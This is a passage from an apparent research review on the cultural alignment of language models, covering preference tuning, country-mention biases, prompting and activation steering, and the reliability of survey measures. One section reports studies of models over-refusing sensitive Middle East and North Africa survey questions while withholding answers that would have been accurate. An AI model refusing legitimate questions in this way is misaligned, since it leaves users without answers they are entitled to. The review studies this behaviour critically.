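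Recruiting different raters may therefore not be enough for cultural alignment. If Egyptian raters see two answers that both give typically American advice about caring for elderly parents, their choice can only show which answer they mind less. The candidate answers also have to differ in the values the raters care about.

### Training on answers that disagree

Bhatia and colleagues then built preference pairs with a deliberate value gap. They took 9,453 prompts on their 11 topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, wrote one supporting and one opposing answer to each. The chosen answer was always the supporting one in one version of the dataset and always the opposing one in the other. The table shows how far each algorithm moved the WildChat-trained Llama model towards the chosen stance.

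| Topic | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

DPO had by far the largest effect. On abortion, the model had been almost entirely neutral, but after DPO at least 84% of its answers took whichever side the preference pairs favored. Preference tuning can therefore change a model's values when the preferred and rejected answers express different ones.

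According to Bhatia and colleagues, DPO amplifies stances that the model already holds after SFT and moves it only partway towards others, because the algorithm measures change from a reference model. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fits this account, since DPO after SFT on WildChat raised its support for immigration by 0.56 but its opposition by only 0.16. The Llama model fits less well, since DPO moved it further towards opposing abortion and climate action than towards supporting them. The reference model does limit how far DPO shifts a model's stances, but clear preference pairs can overcome this.

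SimPO often made Llama more supportive, but it never raised opposition by more than 0.04 on any of the 11 topics. Bhatia and colleagues attribute its modest effects to its margin, since a pair of answers has little further influence once the chosen one leads by the required amount. The margin doesn't explain why supporting answers moved the model so much more than opposing ones. SimPO has no reference model, so a model can evidently keep its behavior from SFT without one.

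PPO changed the WildChat-trained Llama model by no more than 0.14 on any topic. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model, and weakening the penalty produced larger changes. But their figures for Alpaca-trained models don't fit the claim that PPO preserves the values learned in SFT. When the preference data had opposing answers as the chosen ones, PPO raised opposition by 0.37 on immigration, 0.42 on climate action and 0.54 on progressive economic policy. It raised opposition by more than DPO did on eight of the 11 topics.

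In these Alpaca figures, the changes for Llama and Qwen match to two decimal places in every cell, so at least one set is probably a copying error. If the figures are right for either model, PPO's effect depends heavily on the SFT data, probably because PPO learns from answers that the model itself produces. A model that has learned from WildChat to avoid taking sides rarely produces an opposing answer for the reward model to reward.

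Another weakness of the comparison between algorithms is that their learning rates differed. Bhatia and colleagues followed published recommendations for each algorithm, which gave DPO a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. A higher learning rate moves the model further in each training step, so DPO's larger effect may come partly from larger steps. They did vary the penalty in PPO and DPO and the margin in SimPO. They report that a smaller $\beta$ in DPO kept the model closer to its reference, which is hard to reconcile with the theory, since a smaller $\beta$ should weaken the penalty for moving away from it.

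### Why chat models talk about Japan

SFT also seems to affect which countries a model tends to mention when a question names none. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions about culture that named no country, such as which sacred texts people study. The questions covered 66 subjects, from festivals to labor. They asked eight chat models from 2024 and 2025 every question in 24 languages, for a total of 31,680 prompts per model, and counted the countries in the answers.

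About two thirds of the time, the models named a country where the question's language is official. Excluding those answers, they mentioned Japan most, an average of 577 times per language, followed by the United States (414) and India (197). In English, they mentioned Japan even more often than the United States, 2,893 times to 2,028. These counts measure how often the models mention a country, not whether they hold its values.

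To find where the habit begins, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight base models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families with their chat versions, in English only. Average mentions of Japan rose from 148 in the base models to 341 in the chat versions, with increases in all eight pairs. They also report a sharp increase for the United States, but that result is much weaker because mentions rose in four pairs and fell in the other four, including all three Qwen pairs.

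Part of the apparent American gain arises because base models often failed to answer. On average they gave no usable answer to 243 of the 1,320 questions, compared with 13 for the chat models. Per 100 usable answers, mentions of Japan rose from about 14 to 26 from base to chat models, while mentions of the United States fell from about 28 to 26. The Qwen chat models also mentioned China far more than their base models did, so chat training did not make every developer's models alike.

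Ai2, a US non-profit, publishes a version of its OLMo models from after SFT and before preference tuning, so the two stages can be examined separately. The table shows mentions of Japan and the United States at each stage. The two OLMo 3 models share a base model.

| Model | Country | Base | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Japan | 35 | 395 | 478 |
| OLMo 3 7B | United States | 186 | 212 | 171 |
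| OLMo 3 7B Think | Japan | 35 | 453 | 386 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | United States | 186 | 213 | 289 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Japan | 64 | 130 | 163 |
| OLMo 2 7B | United States | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Japan | 61 | 361 | 221 |
| OLMo 2 32B | United States | 216 | 390 | 368 |

In each model, the largest change came with SFT, though the country that gained most was not always Japan. Later training raised Japan's count in two models and lowered it in two, and none returned to the more even spread of its base model. Missing answers can't explain Japan's increase after SFT. The OLMo 3 base model failed to answer 608 questions, but Japan appeared only about 5 times per 100 usable answers, compared with 32 after SFT in the standard version.

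The base models also needed a different prompt, with four example questions and answers. Two were general knowledge questions, and the other two were questions about religion with a country as the answer. When Fernandez de Landa and colleagues gave three of the final OLMo models the same prompt, the counts changed somewhat, but the preference for Japan, the United States and India largely remained.

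They did not examine the SFT data itself. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) examined one of the SFT datasets that Ai2 made for OLMo 3. They used a language model to label 5.6 million texts and prompts, from this and other datasets, by whether each involved culture. Only 12% of the prompts in the OLMo data did, compared with 65% of the documents in a multilingual web collection of the kind developers use to train base models. The share was 18% in UltraFeedback and 24% in a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

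Much of the drop comes from the choice of subjects, since mathematics made up 42% of the OLMo prompts that Sahu and colleagues labelled. But culture also became rarer within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it appeared in 88% of the web documents and 49% of the OLMo prompts. The true drop may be smaller than these figures indicate, because the researchers labelled whole web documents but only the user's side of the later data, and a long page has more room for a cultural reference than a short question.

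Because so little of the SFT data concerns culture, a modest number of examples about Japan could strongly affect which country a model defaults to. Counting those examples in the OLMo data and retraining without them would test this.

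## Refusals on sensitive questions in the Middle East and North Africa

Chat training also teaches models to decline some questions. A refusal contains no opinion to compare with survey responses, so a model can fail to represent a population by not answering. *I Am Aligned, But With Whom?* (Zahraei and Asgari, 2025) studied this for 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The first version covered seven models, and a 2026 revision covered 26, ranging from base models to GPT-5.

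Their 864 questions come from the World Values Survey and the 2022 Arab Opinion Index, a survey of 33,300 people in 14 Arab countries. They classed 29 questions as highly sensitive, on topics that safety training targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence, religious tolerance and women's rights. Chat-trained models refused 23.9% of the highly sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones.

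Part of that difference arises because the researchers defined sensitive topics partly as ones that current models often refuse to discuss. The refusal rates are also somewhat too high. A language model identified the refusals, and when three people checked 500 of them, they found that 27% contained an answer. In some of these, the tested model said it had no survey data but then gave an estimate. Correcting for this reduced the average excess of refusals on sensitive questions across all 26 models from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points.

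The gap in refusal rates between sensitive and benign questions varied widely across models. It was largest in ALLaM, a Saudi model built for Arabic, so a regional focus does not prevent excess refusals. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than benign ones and had the highest accuracy. Model size explained little of this variation, which suggests that the developer's training choices matter more. A team that adapts a finished chat model to a new culture inherits those choices.

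The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 shows where in training the refusals appear. Accuracy here means closeness to the survey average, where 1 is an exact match.

| Training stage | Sensitive questions refused | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Final model | 35.7% | 0.667 |

The base model's figure probably reflects failures to produce a usable answer, since base models did not single out sensitive questions in this way. After SFT, refusals roughly doubled at each stage, while the accuracy of the remaining answers did not fall. Models might have learned to refuse questions they would have got wrong, which would raise accuracy without improving any answers. However, the smaller OLMo model's accuracy also rose from 0.513 to 0.581 on the questions it answered at all four stages.

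Bhatia and colleagues' models learned to refuse during SFT because their SFT data contained many refusals. In OLMo, refusals increased after SFT. The two results are compatible if refusals increase at whichever stage has data or rewards that favor refusing.

### Estimating the answer behind a refusal

Even when a model writes a refusal, it gives some probability to each numbered answer option. Zahraei and Asgari took these probabilities at the point where the answer would begin and rescaled them to add up to 1. They then calculated the average answer that these probabilities imply, $v_m$, and compared it with the country's average, $v_c$:

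$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|v_m - v_c|}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}$$

The denominator is the length of the answer scale. Suppose a model refuses to answer a question with options numbered 1 to 4 but assigns them probabilities of 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%. The implied answer is their weighted average, 2.8. If the country's average is 3.0, the model is off by 0.2 on a scale of length 3, so its score is 1 − 0.2/3, or about 0.93.

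On the 29 sensitive questions, the distributions behind refusals scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave. Zahraei and Asgari conclude that models often refuse to give answers that would have been more accurate than the ones they do give.

The difference is small, about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. It also depends on assuming that the probabilities are meaningful even when the model refuses to answer. When models did answer, the most probable option matched their written answer 92.5% of the time, but that can't show what the probabilities mean when a model refuses. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities often disagree with what chat models write, and that refusals are a major cause. In a follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), one model refused all 895 questions in a category, which a score based only on first-token probabilities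 would not reveal. The letter probabilities that Ryan and colleagues used to measure opinions have the same limitation.

The method is also sensitive to how the options are labelled, a problem that *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes in language models' survey answers generally. When Zahraei and Asgari reversed the labels for one model, its score on a sensitive question changed by 0.147 on average, about five times the difference they were trying to explain. The changes went in both directions, so they may partly cancel out over many questions, but there were only 29.

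A wider test used the 222 questions, about a quarter of all 864, that three language models rated most sensitive. These included the original 29. On these questions, refused answers no longer scored better on average than given ones. The full distributions behind refusals were still closer to the survey's than those behind given answers, but by less than half as much as on the original questions. The evidence that refusals withhold more accurate answers is therefore limited to a few topics that safety training targets directly.

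It is also unclear whether the withheld answers reflect knowledge of particular countries. Zahraei and Asgari checked whether the probabilities behind a refusal favored the majority answer in the country named in the prompt over majority answers elsewhere. For most models, they did so only slightly or not at all. The probabilities might reflect rough knowledge of opinion in the region, or they might just be more evenly spread when a model refuses, which would bring them closer to the views of any divided public. The second explanation is less convincing because refused answers had an advantage on sensitive questions but no significant one on benign questions.

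### Withheld answers and wrong answers

Zahraei and Asgari distinguish two ways a model can fail on a sensitive question. It can refuse even though its probabilities point to an accurate answer, or answer freely but incorrectly. They put 11 of the 29 questions in the first group and nine, mostly about gender equality, in the second. The table gives averages for chat-trained models asked to answer as a citizen of each country.

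| Topic | Questions | Refused | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ people | 3 | 42% | 0.58 |
| Domestic violence | 3 | 27% | 0.84 |
| Gender equality | 8 | 22% | 0.58 |
| Religious tolerance | 6 | 21% | 0.67 |

Domestic violence fits the first kind of failure best, since models often refused but were accurate when they answered. Zahraei and Asgari also describe answers about LGBTQ+ people as reasonably accurate, but those answers got the same score as answers about gender equality, their main example of wrong answers. Models seem to both refuse often and answer wrongly when asked about LGBTQ+ people.

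If a model withholds an accurate answer, the developer needs to change when it refuses rather than train it further on Jordanian opinion. Rewording the question may be enough. Asking how an average citizen would respond, instead of asking the model to answer as one, reduced refusals of sensitive questions from 24.1% to 17.6%. The distributions behind the remaining refusals were less accurate than the answers given, which is consistent with the new wording having drawn out the more accurate ones. Zahraei and Asgari also made refusals more or less frequent by intervening inside a few open models, which supports the idea that some answers are available but withheld.

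Rewording the prompt to ask what a citizen would say, instead of asking the model to answer as one, doesn't help every model. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared the two prompts on 101 World Values Survey questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave usable answers 86.1% of the time when answering as a citizen and 79.0% when predicting what one would say, with refusals concentrated in Arabic. GPT-5.4 gave usable answers about 97% of the time with either prompt.

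Removing refusals would not correct a model that answers wrongly, and would expose more of its errors. Such a model needs better information about the country, which its later training may not supply. Sahu and colleagues argue that methods applied only when a model is in use wrongly assume it already has enough cultural knowledge.

### Asking in Arabic, Persian or Turkish

Zahraei and Asgari found that, on average, models represented people such as Egyptians less accurately in their own language than in English. When models answered as a citizen, switching from English lowered accuracy by 0.016 in Arabic, 0.036 in Persian and 0.054 in Turkish. When they predicted a citizen's answer, the losses were 0.033, 0.092 and 0.076. Poor translation is an unlikely explanation, because Arabic had the smallest losses even though bilingual reviewers rated its translations lowest, at 4.29 out of 5.

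Models answering as a citizen also refused fewer sensitive questions in the local language (16.2%) than in English (24.1%), but the lower refusal rate did not mean better representation.

Models also distinguished less between countries when asked in Arabic. They gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English. The surveys show clear differences, with North African countries in one group and Gulf states in another. The models seem to treat Arabic as a cue to answer as a general Arab respondent, which partly overrides the country named in the prompt.

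Other studies also find that the prompt's language changes models' answers, but they disagree on the direction. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* reports that the prompt's language can steer models towards a country's opinions. Wedgwood and colleagues found that changing the language without naming a country moved Gemini slightly closer to survey answers and three other models slightly further away. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that, when the country was already stated, using a user's native language made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested 11 models and found that the effect varied by topic, and no language consistently pushed answers in one direction. Developers can't assume that answering in someone's language will bring a model closer to that person's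 values.

### Whether a model should voice the majority's view

The 2025 version of Zahraei and Asgari's study treated strong preferences behind refusals as hidden bias, but the revision treats some of them as withheld cultural knowledge. Both descriptions can fit the same probabilities. Libyans gave homosexuality an average of 1.1 on a scale where 1 means never justifiable, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on 1 is right about Libyan opinion, but many people would object if it gave that answer as its own opinion.

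A model gets the same survey score for correctly predicting a Libyan's answer as for endorsing it, although reporting a view is different from voicing it. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) makes a similar point about its own method, which helps a model report what a population said but does not show that the majority's preference should govern a decision.

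The case for voicing local views starts from the premise that no alternative is neutral. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that building AI on a single moral doctrine would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) points out that a refusal also conveys an opinion. Safety rules have authors and raters too, but *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* found only eight safety datasets that report both the demographics and geography of their raters. A Jordanian could fairly ask why the judgments of unknown raters should outrank those of most Jordanians.

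Some researchers build training data from local views without filtering them. The pipeline behind *PLURAL* (2026) takes survey answers, including the view that men should have more right to jobs than women, and turns them into text that justifies them. The paper leaves it to others to decide how to handle controversial values.

The main objection is that a national majority does not represent everyone in the country. In *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers*, Vicsek, Vancsó and colleagues (2024) presented ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard with statements such as the claim that being gay is wrong. Some prompts added that the user lived in Russia or Saudi Arabia, or was an Orthodox Christian or a conservative Muslim. ChatGPT tended to call for respect for differing cultural views, while Bard more often appealed to human rights. Both expressed different levels of support for LGBTQ+ people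 when the prompt included the user's background.

Vicsek and colleagues argue that deferring to a culture treats it as unanimous and ignores the coercion and propaganda that help shape it. This is a serious problem for surveys about homosexuality in countries that punish it, because some people there may not answer honestly. Training a model towards the majority view can also erase disagreement. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found that when cultural alignment improved, models' answers consistently became substantially less diverse.

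Critics of majority rule therefore want limits that no local majority can override. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) proposes human rights, while acknowledging the objection that they are less universal than their name implies. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) proposes minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and allows for cultural differences beyond them. These standards would stop a model from helping with bribes even where people consider bribery normal. The standards give less direct guidance on gay rights, because in some countries the law itself is the problem, and Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate question.

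Current models do not apply a consistent minimum standard for human rights across languages. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, asked 11 models about governments restricting rights, on a scale from 1 (strong rejection of the restriction) to 5 (strong endorsement). On the same scenarios, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Most of the models were more willing to endorse restrictions in Chinese and Hindi than in English.

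Models have little reason to refuse questions about what a population thinks, since an accurate answer does not endorse the view. Requests for advice are different, because the person asking may belong to a minority that the majority's view would harm. For example, a model that has learned to answer like the average Saudi would not help a gay man in Riyadh who asks whether something is wrong with him.

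## Instructing a finished chat model to answer as another culture

The simplest way to adapt a chat model to another country is to name the country in the prompt. This leaves the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged, so it works even with models offered only as an online service. More elaborate methods add survey answers to the prompt, search for better wording, or change the model's internal activity as it answers. Most of them try to make the model's answers match survey responses.

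### Naming the country

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, gave five OpenAI models ten questions from the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine the WVS with a European counterpart. Political scientists use these questions to place countries on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. One axis runs from "survival" values, such as putting economic security first, to "self-expression" values, such as accepting homosexuality. The other runs from traditional values, such as considering God important, to secular ones. Tao and colleagues placed each model's answers on the map and measured their distance from each country.

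When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the models which country they were from brought their answers closer to those of people in many countries, but for some countries it didn't help or made the match worse.

In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), Eren, Cook and colleagues repeated the test on five open models. Without a country in the prompt, the models' answers were close together towards the self-expression end of the map, and their average distance from the surveyed countries was between 2.2 and 3.2 units. Adding "You are a citizen of" and the country's name reduced it to between 1.0 and 2.0. Part of that gain may have little to do with the country named, because a model that starts near one edge of the map gets closer to most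 countries just by moving towards the middle. Comparing the results with a model that gives the same answers, from the middle of the map, for every country would show how much of the gain is specific to the country named.

Results from a different survey are more mixed. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) used the Values Survey Module, 24 questions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede developed to score countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. They had eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, take the survey 50 times with no country named and 50 times as each of six countries. They added up the differences between each model's six scores and the country's.

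Naming the country reduced the total distance from the target for seven of the eight models, by 24% for DeepSeek V3.1 but only 4% for GPT-4.1. The eighth, Llama 3.1, moved away from the target in five of the six countries, and its total distance rose by more than a quarter. Results also varied by country.

| Country named | Change in distance, all eight models |
|---|---|
| India | −22.3% |
| Japan | −19.1% |
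| China | −17.2% |
| United States | −13.2% |
| Iran | +3.5% |
| France | +13.6% |

The models still matched the United States best. They were off by about 19 points per dimension when answering as Americans and 31 when answering as French people. When told to answer for France, all eight models came closer to the real American scores than to the real French ones.

These distances depend heavily on a few questions. Hofstede's formulas multiply differences between average answers by 25 to 40, so a half-point change on a five-point scale in one average can move a country's score by 20 points, as much as the models' average error for the United States. Luther and Brown traced most of the variation in each dimension to one or two questions.

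### Asking in the local language

A prompt can also suggest a country through its language. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that models expressed fairly consistent values within one language but different values when asked the same question in another. Zahraei and Asgari's results for Arabic, Persian and Turkish show that switching languages can make answers less accurate.

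Asking in the survey's original languages worked better for everyday norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tested how well models estimate the ratings that people in different societies would give everyday situations. For 16 societies, 30 of the questions were repeated in the languages of the original survey. Errors fell by 0.02 to 0.11 scale points, and the models' estimates tracked differences between societies slightly better.

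Language is a weaker cue than an explicit country name. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two and found a gap of more than 10% in most of the models it tested. Many models gave a locally appropriate answer when the prompt named the culture, but not when the language was the only clue. Naming the culture also made the answers less diverse.

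### Giving survey answers as examples

Chat models can pick up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Choenni and Shutova (2025), in *Self-Alignment*, used it to show models how a country's people had answered related questions. They turned WVS questions into 237 statements with two possible answers. Before each new statement, they put five others, each completed with the majority answer in the target country. For example, before asking about immigration and terrorism, one prompt included statements disagreeing that immigration increases crime and agreeing that it strengthens cultural diversity.

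Each question was asked ten times. On 117 of the 237 questions, Llama 3 8B failed to give the American majority's answer every time. Adding five examples with similar wording improved its answers to 73% of those questions and worsened them for 18%. Random examples helped less. Across five models and 14 languages, each matched to one country, the share of questions with improved answers ranged from 49% for BLOOMz in Urdu to 76% for Llama 3 in Romanian.

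These percentages are probably too favorable. Choenni and Shutova looked only at questions that a model had got at least partly wrong, so they didn't count correct answers that became wrong when the examples were added. Some improvement would also happen by chance, since a model that misses once in ten attempts will often do better in the next ten. Their target also treats each country as unanimous. If 55% of Romanians agree with a statement, a model scores best by agreeing every time. Choenni and Shutova acknowledge this problem and suggest that a model could be less certain where people are divided.

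### Searching for a better prompt

Eren and colleagues also automated the search for wording with DSPy, a prompt-optimisation tool. One language model proposes instructions, the target model answers the ten map questions under each, and the program keeps the instruction that gives the smallest average distance from a set of training countries. They then tested the chosen instruction on countries they had left out of the search.

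The table gives average distances for the most successful version, in which GPT-OSS 120B proposed the instructions.

| Target model | No country named | Country named | DSPy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

For four of the five models, the search worked better than just naming the country in the prompt. It also depended on having a capable model write the instructions. When a 1-billion-parameter model wrote them, Gemma did worse than it did with just the country's name.

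The search never used the test countries, so these gains carried over from some cultures to others. But the search and the test used the same ten questions, so the results don't show whether the prompts would help with other questions. Eren and colleagues warn that a shorter distance on the map does not mean a model will behave appropriately in conversation or when summarising documents.

### Learned soft prompts

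A model converts each token in a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt is a set of such lists that researchers optimise directly instead of choosing words. In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025) trained one ten-token soft prompt for each combination of four models and four countries: Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India.

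They optimised these prompts against Hofstede's six scores, which can only be calculated once a model has answered the whole survey, so the usual method of adjusting numbers after each answer doesn't work. They used differential evolution instead, which starts with several candidate prompts, combines and alters them, and keeps those with the lowest average error. Each search took about 24 hours on one high-end processor.

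The error on Hofstede's survey fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and country. For Llama 3.2 3B and Saudi Arabia, it dropped from 37.1 to 7.7 points. Masoud and colleagues optimised and measured on the same questions, so this shows that the search worked but not that its results generalize. On the WVS, which the search had not used, prompts with handwritten cultural examples had a lower error than the optimised prompts in nine of the 16 combinations, including all four for Saudi Arabia.

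Masoud and colleagues also compared written answers, using three OpenAI models as judges. In 15 trial runs with different search settings for China, the run with the lowest error on Hofstede's survey also tied for the lowest error on the WVS. Yet its written answers scored only 10 out of 100, while most other runs scored between 65 and 80. One possible cause is that they counted any survey answer that didn't fit the scale as a middle answer, so a soft prompt could damage the model's writing without being penalized for it.

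### Steering internal activations

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to these activations to shift the model's answers in a chosen direction. This requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can do it only with open models.

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) built steering vectors for the two axes of the cultural map. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn ten WVS questions into scenarios with two options. For a question about religion, the choice in one scenario is whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They used 300 scenarios to build the vectors and another 300 to test them.

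For each scenario, they recorded the activations with the option from one end of the axis, $a_i^+$, and with the option from the other end, $a_i^-$. The average difference over $n$ scenarios gives the vector $v$, which they added to the activations $h$ at four layers:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i^+ - a_i^-), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

The strength $\alpha$ determines how far the model moves. Dang and colleagues chose the value that brought the model's answers closest to the target country's position on the map. Nothing about any country goes into the vector.

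The experiment covered Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam, using three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The table shows how far each model's survey answers were from India's. The detailed profile given to the model described how Indians typically answer the ten survey questions.

| Model | No country named | Country named | Detailed profile | Profile and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 3.66 | 3.59 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
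| Llama 3.2 | 2.45 | 2.58 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
| Qwen 3 | 3.59 | 3.48 | 2.40 | 0.63 |

Naming the country alone significantly improved the results in only one of 12 cases across the four countries. That is much less improvement than Eren and colleagues found, perhaps because these models are far smaller, or because a country's name changes answers to survey questions more than choices in a concrete situation. Steering combined with the profile significantly improved the results for every model and country except Gemma answering for Denmark.

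However, the profiles came from the same ten questions as the scenarios, so the model had effectively seen the target country's answers. The profiles also describe the typical Dane as "Not very happy" and the typical Mexican as "Not at all happy", which suggests that Dang and colleagues read the happiness scale backwards. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both the survey questions and matching scenarios, their survey answers significantly predicted their scenario choices for only six of the ten questions, and for one of those six, on trust, the relationship was in the wrong direction.

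Steering was also imprecise. Pushing a model along one axis of the map moved it along the other by 72% to 81% as much, on average. The two axes are also correlated among real countries, at 0.47, so the models may have learned a real pattern. But this link makes it harder to steer a model toward a country that is both traditional and high in self-expression. Gemma's accuracy on a general knowledge test also fell, from 60.8% to about 53%, when it was given the profile and a steering vector.

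Other steering experiments have had mixed results. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* reports that single vectors worked across languages and tasks. In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), vectors built from differences between languages improved cultural knowledge for some regions and reduced it for others, with no reliable gain overall. *YaPO* (2026) learns vectors in a representation that separates a model's activations into more distinct features, to reduce unwanted side effects.

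### Testing the tests

All of these methods assume that a survey score measures something stable about a model. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested that assumption on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They divided it into three parts:

- Stability: a model's cultural alignment stays about the same when the format of the test changes.
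- Extrapolability: alignment with a culture on a few issues predicts alignment with it on others.
- Steerability: a prompt can reliably make a model take a particular culture's perspective.

The stability test used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only their presentation, either by reversing the order of the options or by having the model reply with an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. A change of format could therefore shift a model's answers more than human answers typically differ between countries.

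Khan and colleagues also tested preferences indirectly through hiring decisions. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters to suggest opposite ends of each of Hofstede's dimensions, such as individualism and collectivism. The models then rated 100 pairs of letters for each dimension, and the researchers varied the task.

| What changed | Dimensions significantly affected, out of 6 | Largest effect |
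|---|---|---|
| Comparing letters or rating each separately | 3 | 0.17 |
| Scale with 4, 5 or 6 points | 5 | 0.09 |
| Rating as a manager, applicant or career coach | 3 | 0.37 |
| Giving reasons before the rating or not | 3 | 0.77 |

The effect sizes for comparing letters and for giving reasons need some caution, because Khan and colleagues multiplied each group's average rating by its share of the ratings before subtracting. If one group supplied 60% of the ratings and the other 40%, and both averaged 0.5, the effect would be 0.1 even though the groups didn't differ. Their significance tests don't have this problem and still show that the format mattered for about half or more of the dimensions.

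To test extrapolability, they divided 65 countries among the five models and had each model answer Hofstede's survey as each country assigned to it. They grouped similar countries using all six dimensions, then checked whether fewer dimensions gave the same groups. With only one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance.

Real countries' scores behaved the same way, so this result reflects Hofstede's dimensions as much as it reflects language models. It is also an indirect test of whether alignment on some issues predicts alignment on others. A different model answered for each set of countries, so some of the differences between countries may be differences between models. Still, a model that matches Japan on individualism may not match it on anything else.

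To test steerability, Khan and colleagues asked the models to answer the 180 questions as people from 15 countries, using an existing cultural prompt and one they optimised with DSPy on half of the questions. With the existing prompt, the average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries' answers. The optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. A country's answers were therefore usually closer to another country's than to those of a model told to represent it.

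The first ratio, 6.14, seems too large to be explained by gaps in cultural knowledge alone. If countries typically differ by about 0.114 on each question, it implies an error of around 0.7, but a model that always answered at the midpoint could never be off by more than 0.5. The models may have misread the scale. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) describes how this can happen when a prompt gives a numeric scale without defining its ends. A model that reverses the scale will rank countries backwards, even if its information about them is correct.

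The optimised prompt's ratio implies an error of about 0.22, which is more plausible. Some of that error is unavoidable if the models had to pick one of four options while the countries' figures were averages, because an average can be up to 0.17 from the nearest option. The steerability result is therefore good evidence that prompts fall short, but the ratios make the shortfall look larger than it is.

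Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. When they asked the model to compare lives in 11 countries without a neutral option, it favored some countries. When they added "No preference", it chose that every time. They therefore warn against treating forced choices as evidence of deep biases. But the neutral answer may also come from training, as in the models that Bhatia and colleagues taught to avoid taking sides. So neither format necessarily reveals what would influence the model's decisions elsewhere.

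### Middling answers and missing differences

Some models answer near the middle of the scale no matter which country the prompt names. In *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier version of the steering study, Dang and Masud report that 40% of Qwen's answers to direct survey questions stayed at 5 or 6 out of 10 regardless of the cultural instructions. Such a model will look moderately close to many countries even though it doesn't represent any of them.

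Models make countries look too similar. In the study of everyday norms, every model estimated less variation between the 90 societies than the survey had measured. Prompting in the local language instead of English removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) similarly found that naming a country moved a model only part of the way to that country's position on the cultural map.

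Models also understate disagreement within each country, as Ziaei found. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* reports that simulated answers for a country varied much less than real ones. It proposes building a set of simulated people whose values vary as much as those of the survey's respondents, instead of asking the model to answer as a typical citizen.

### Measuring consensus

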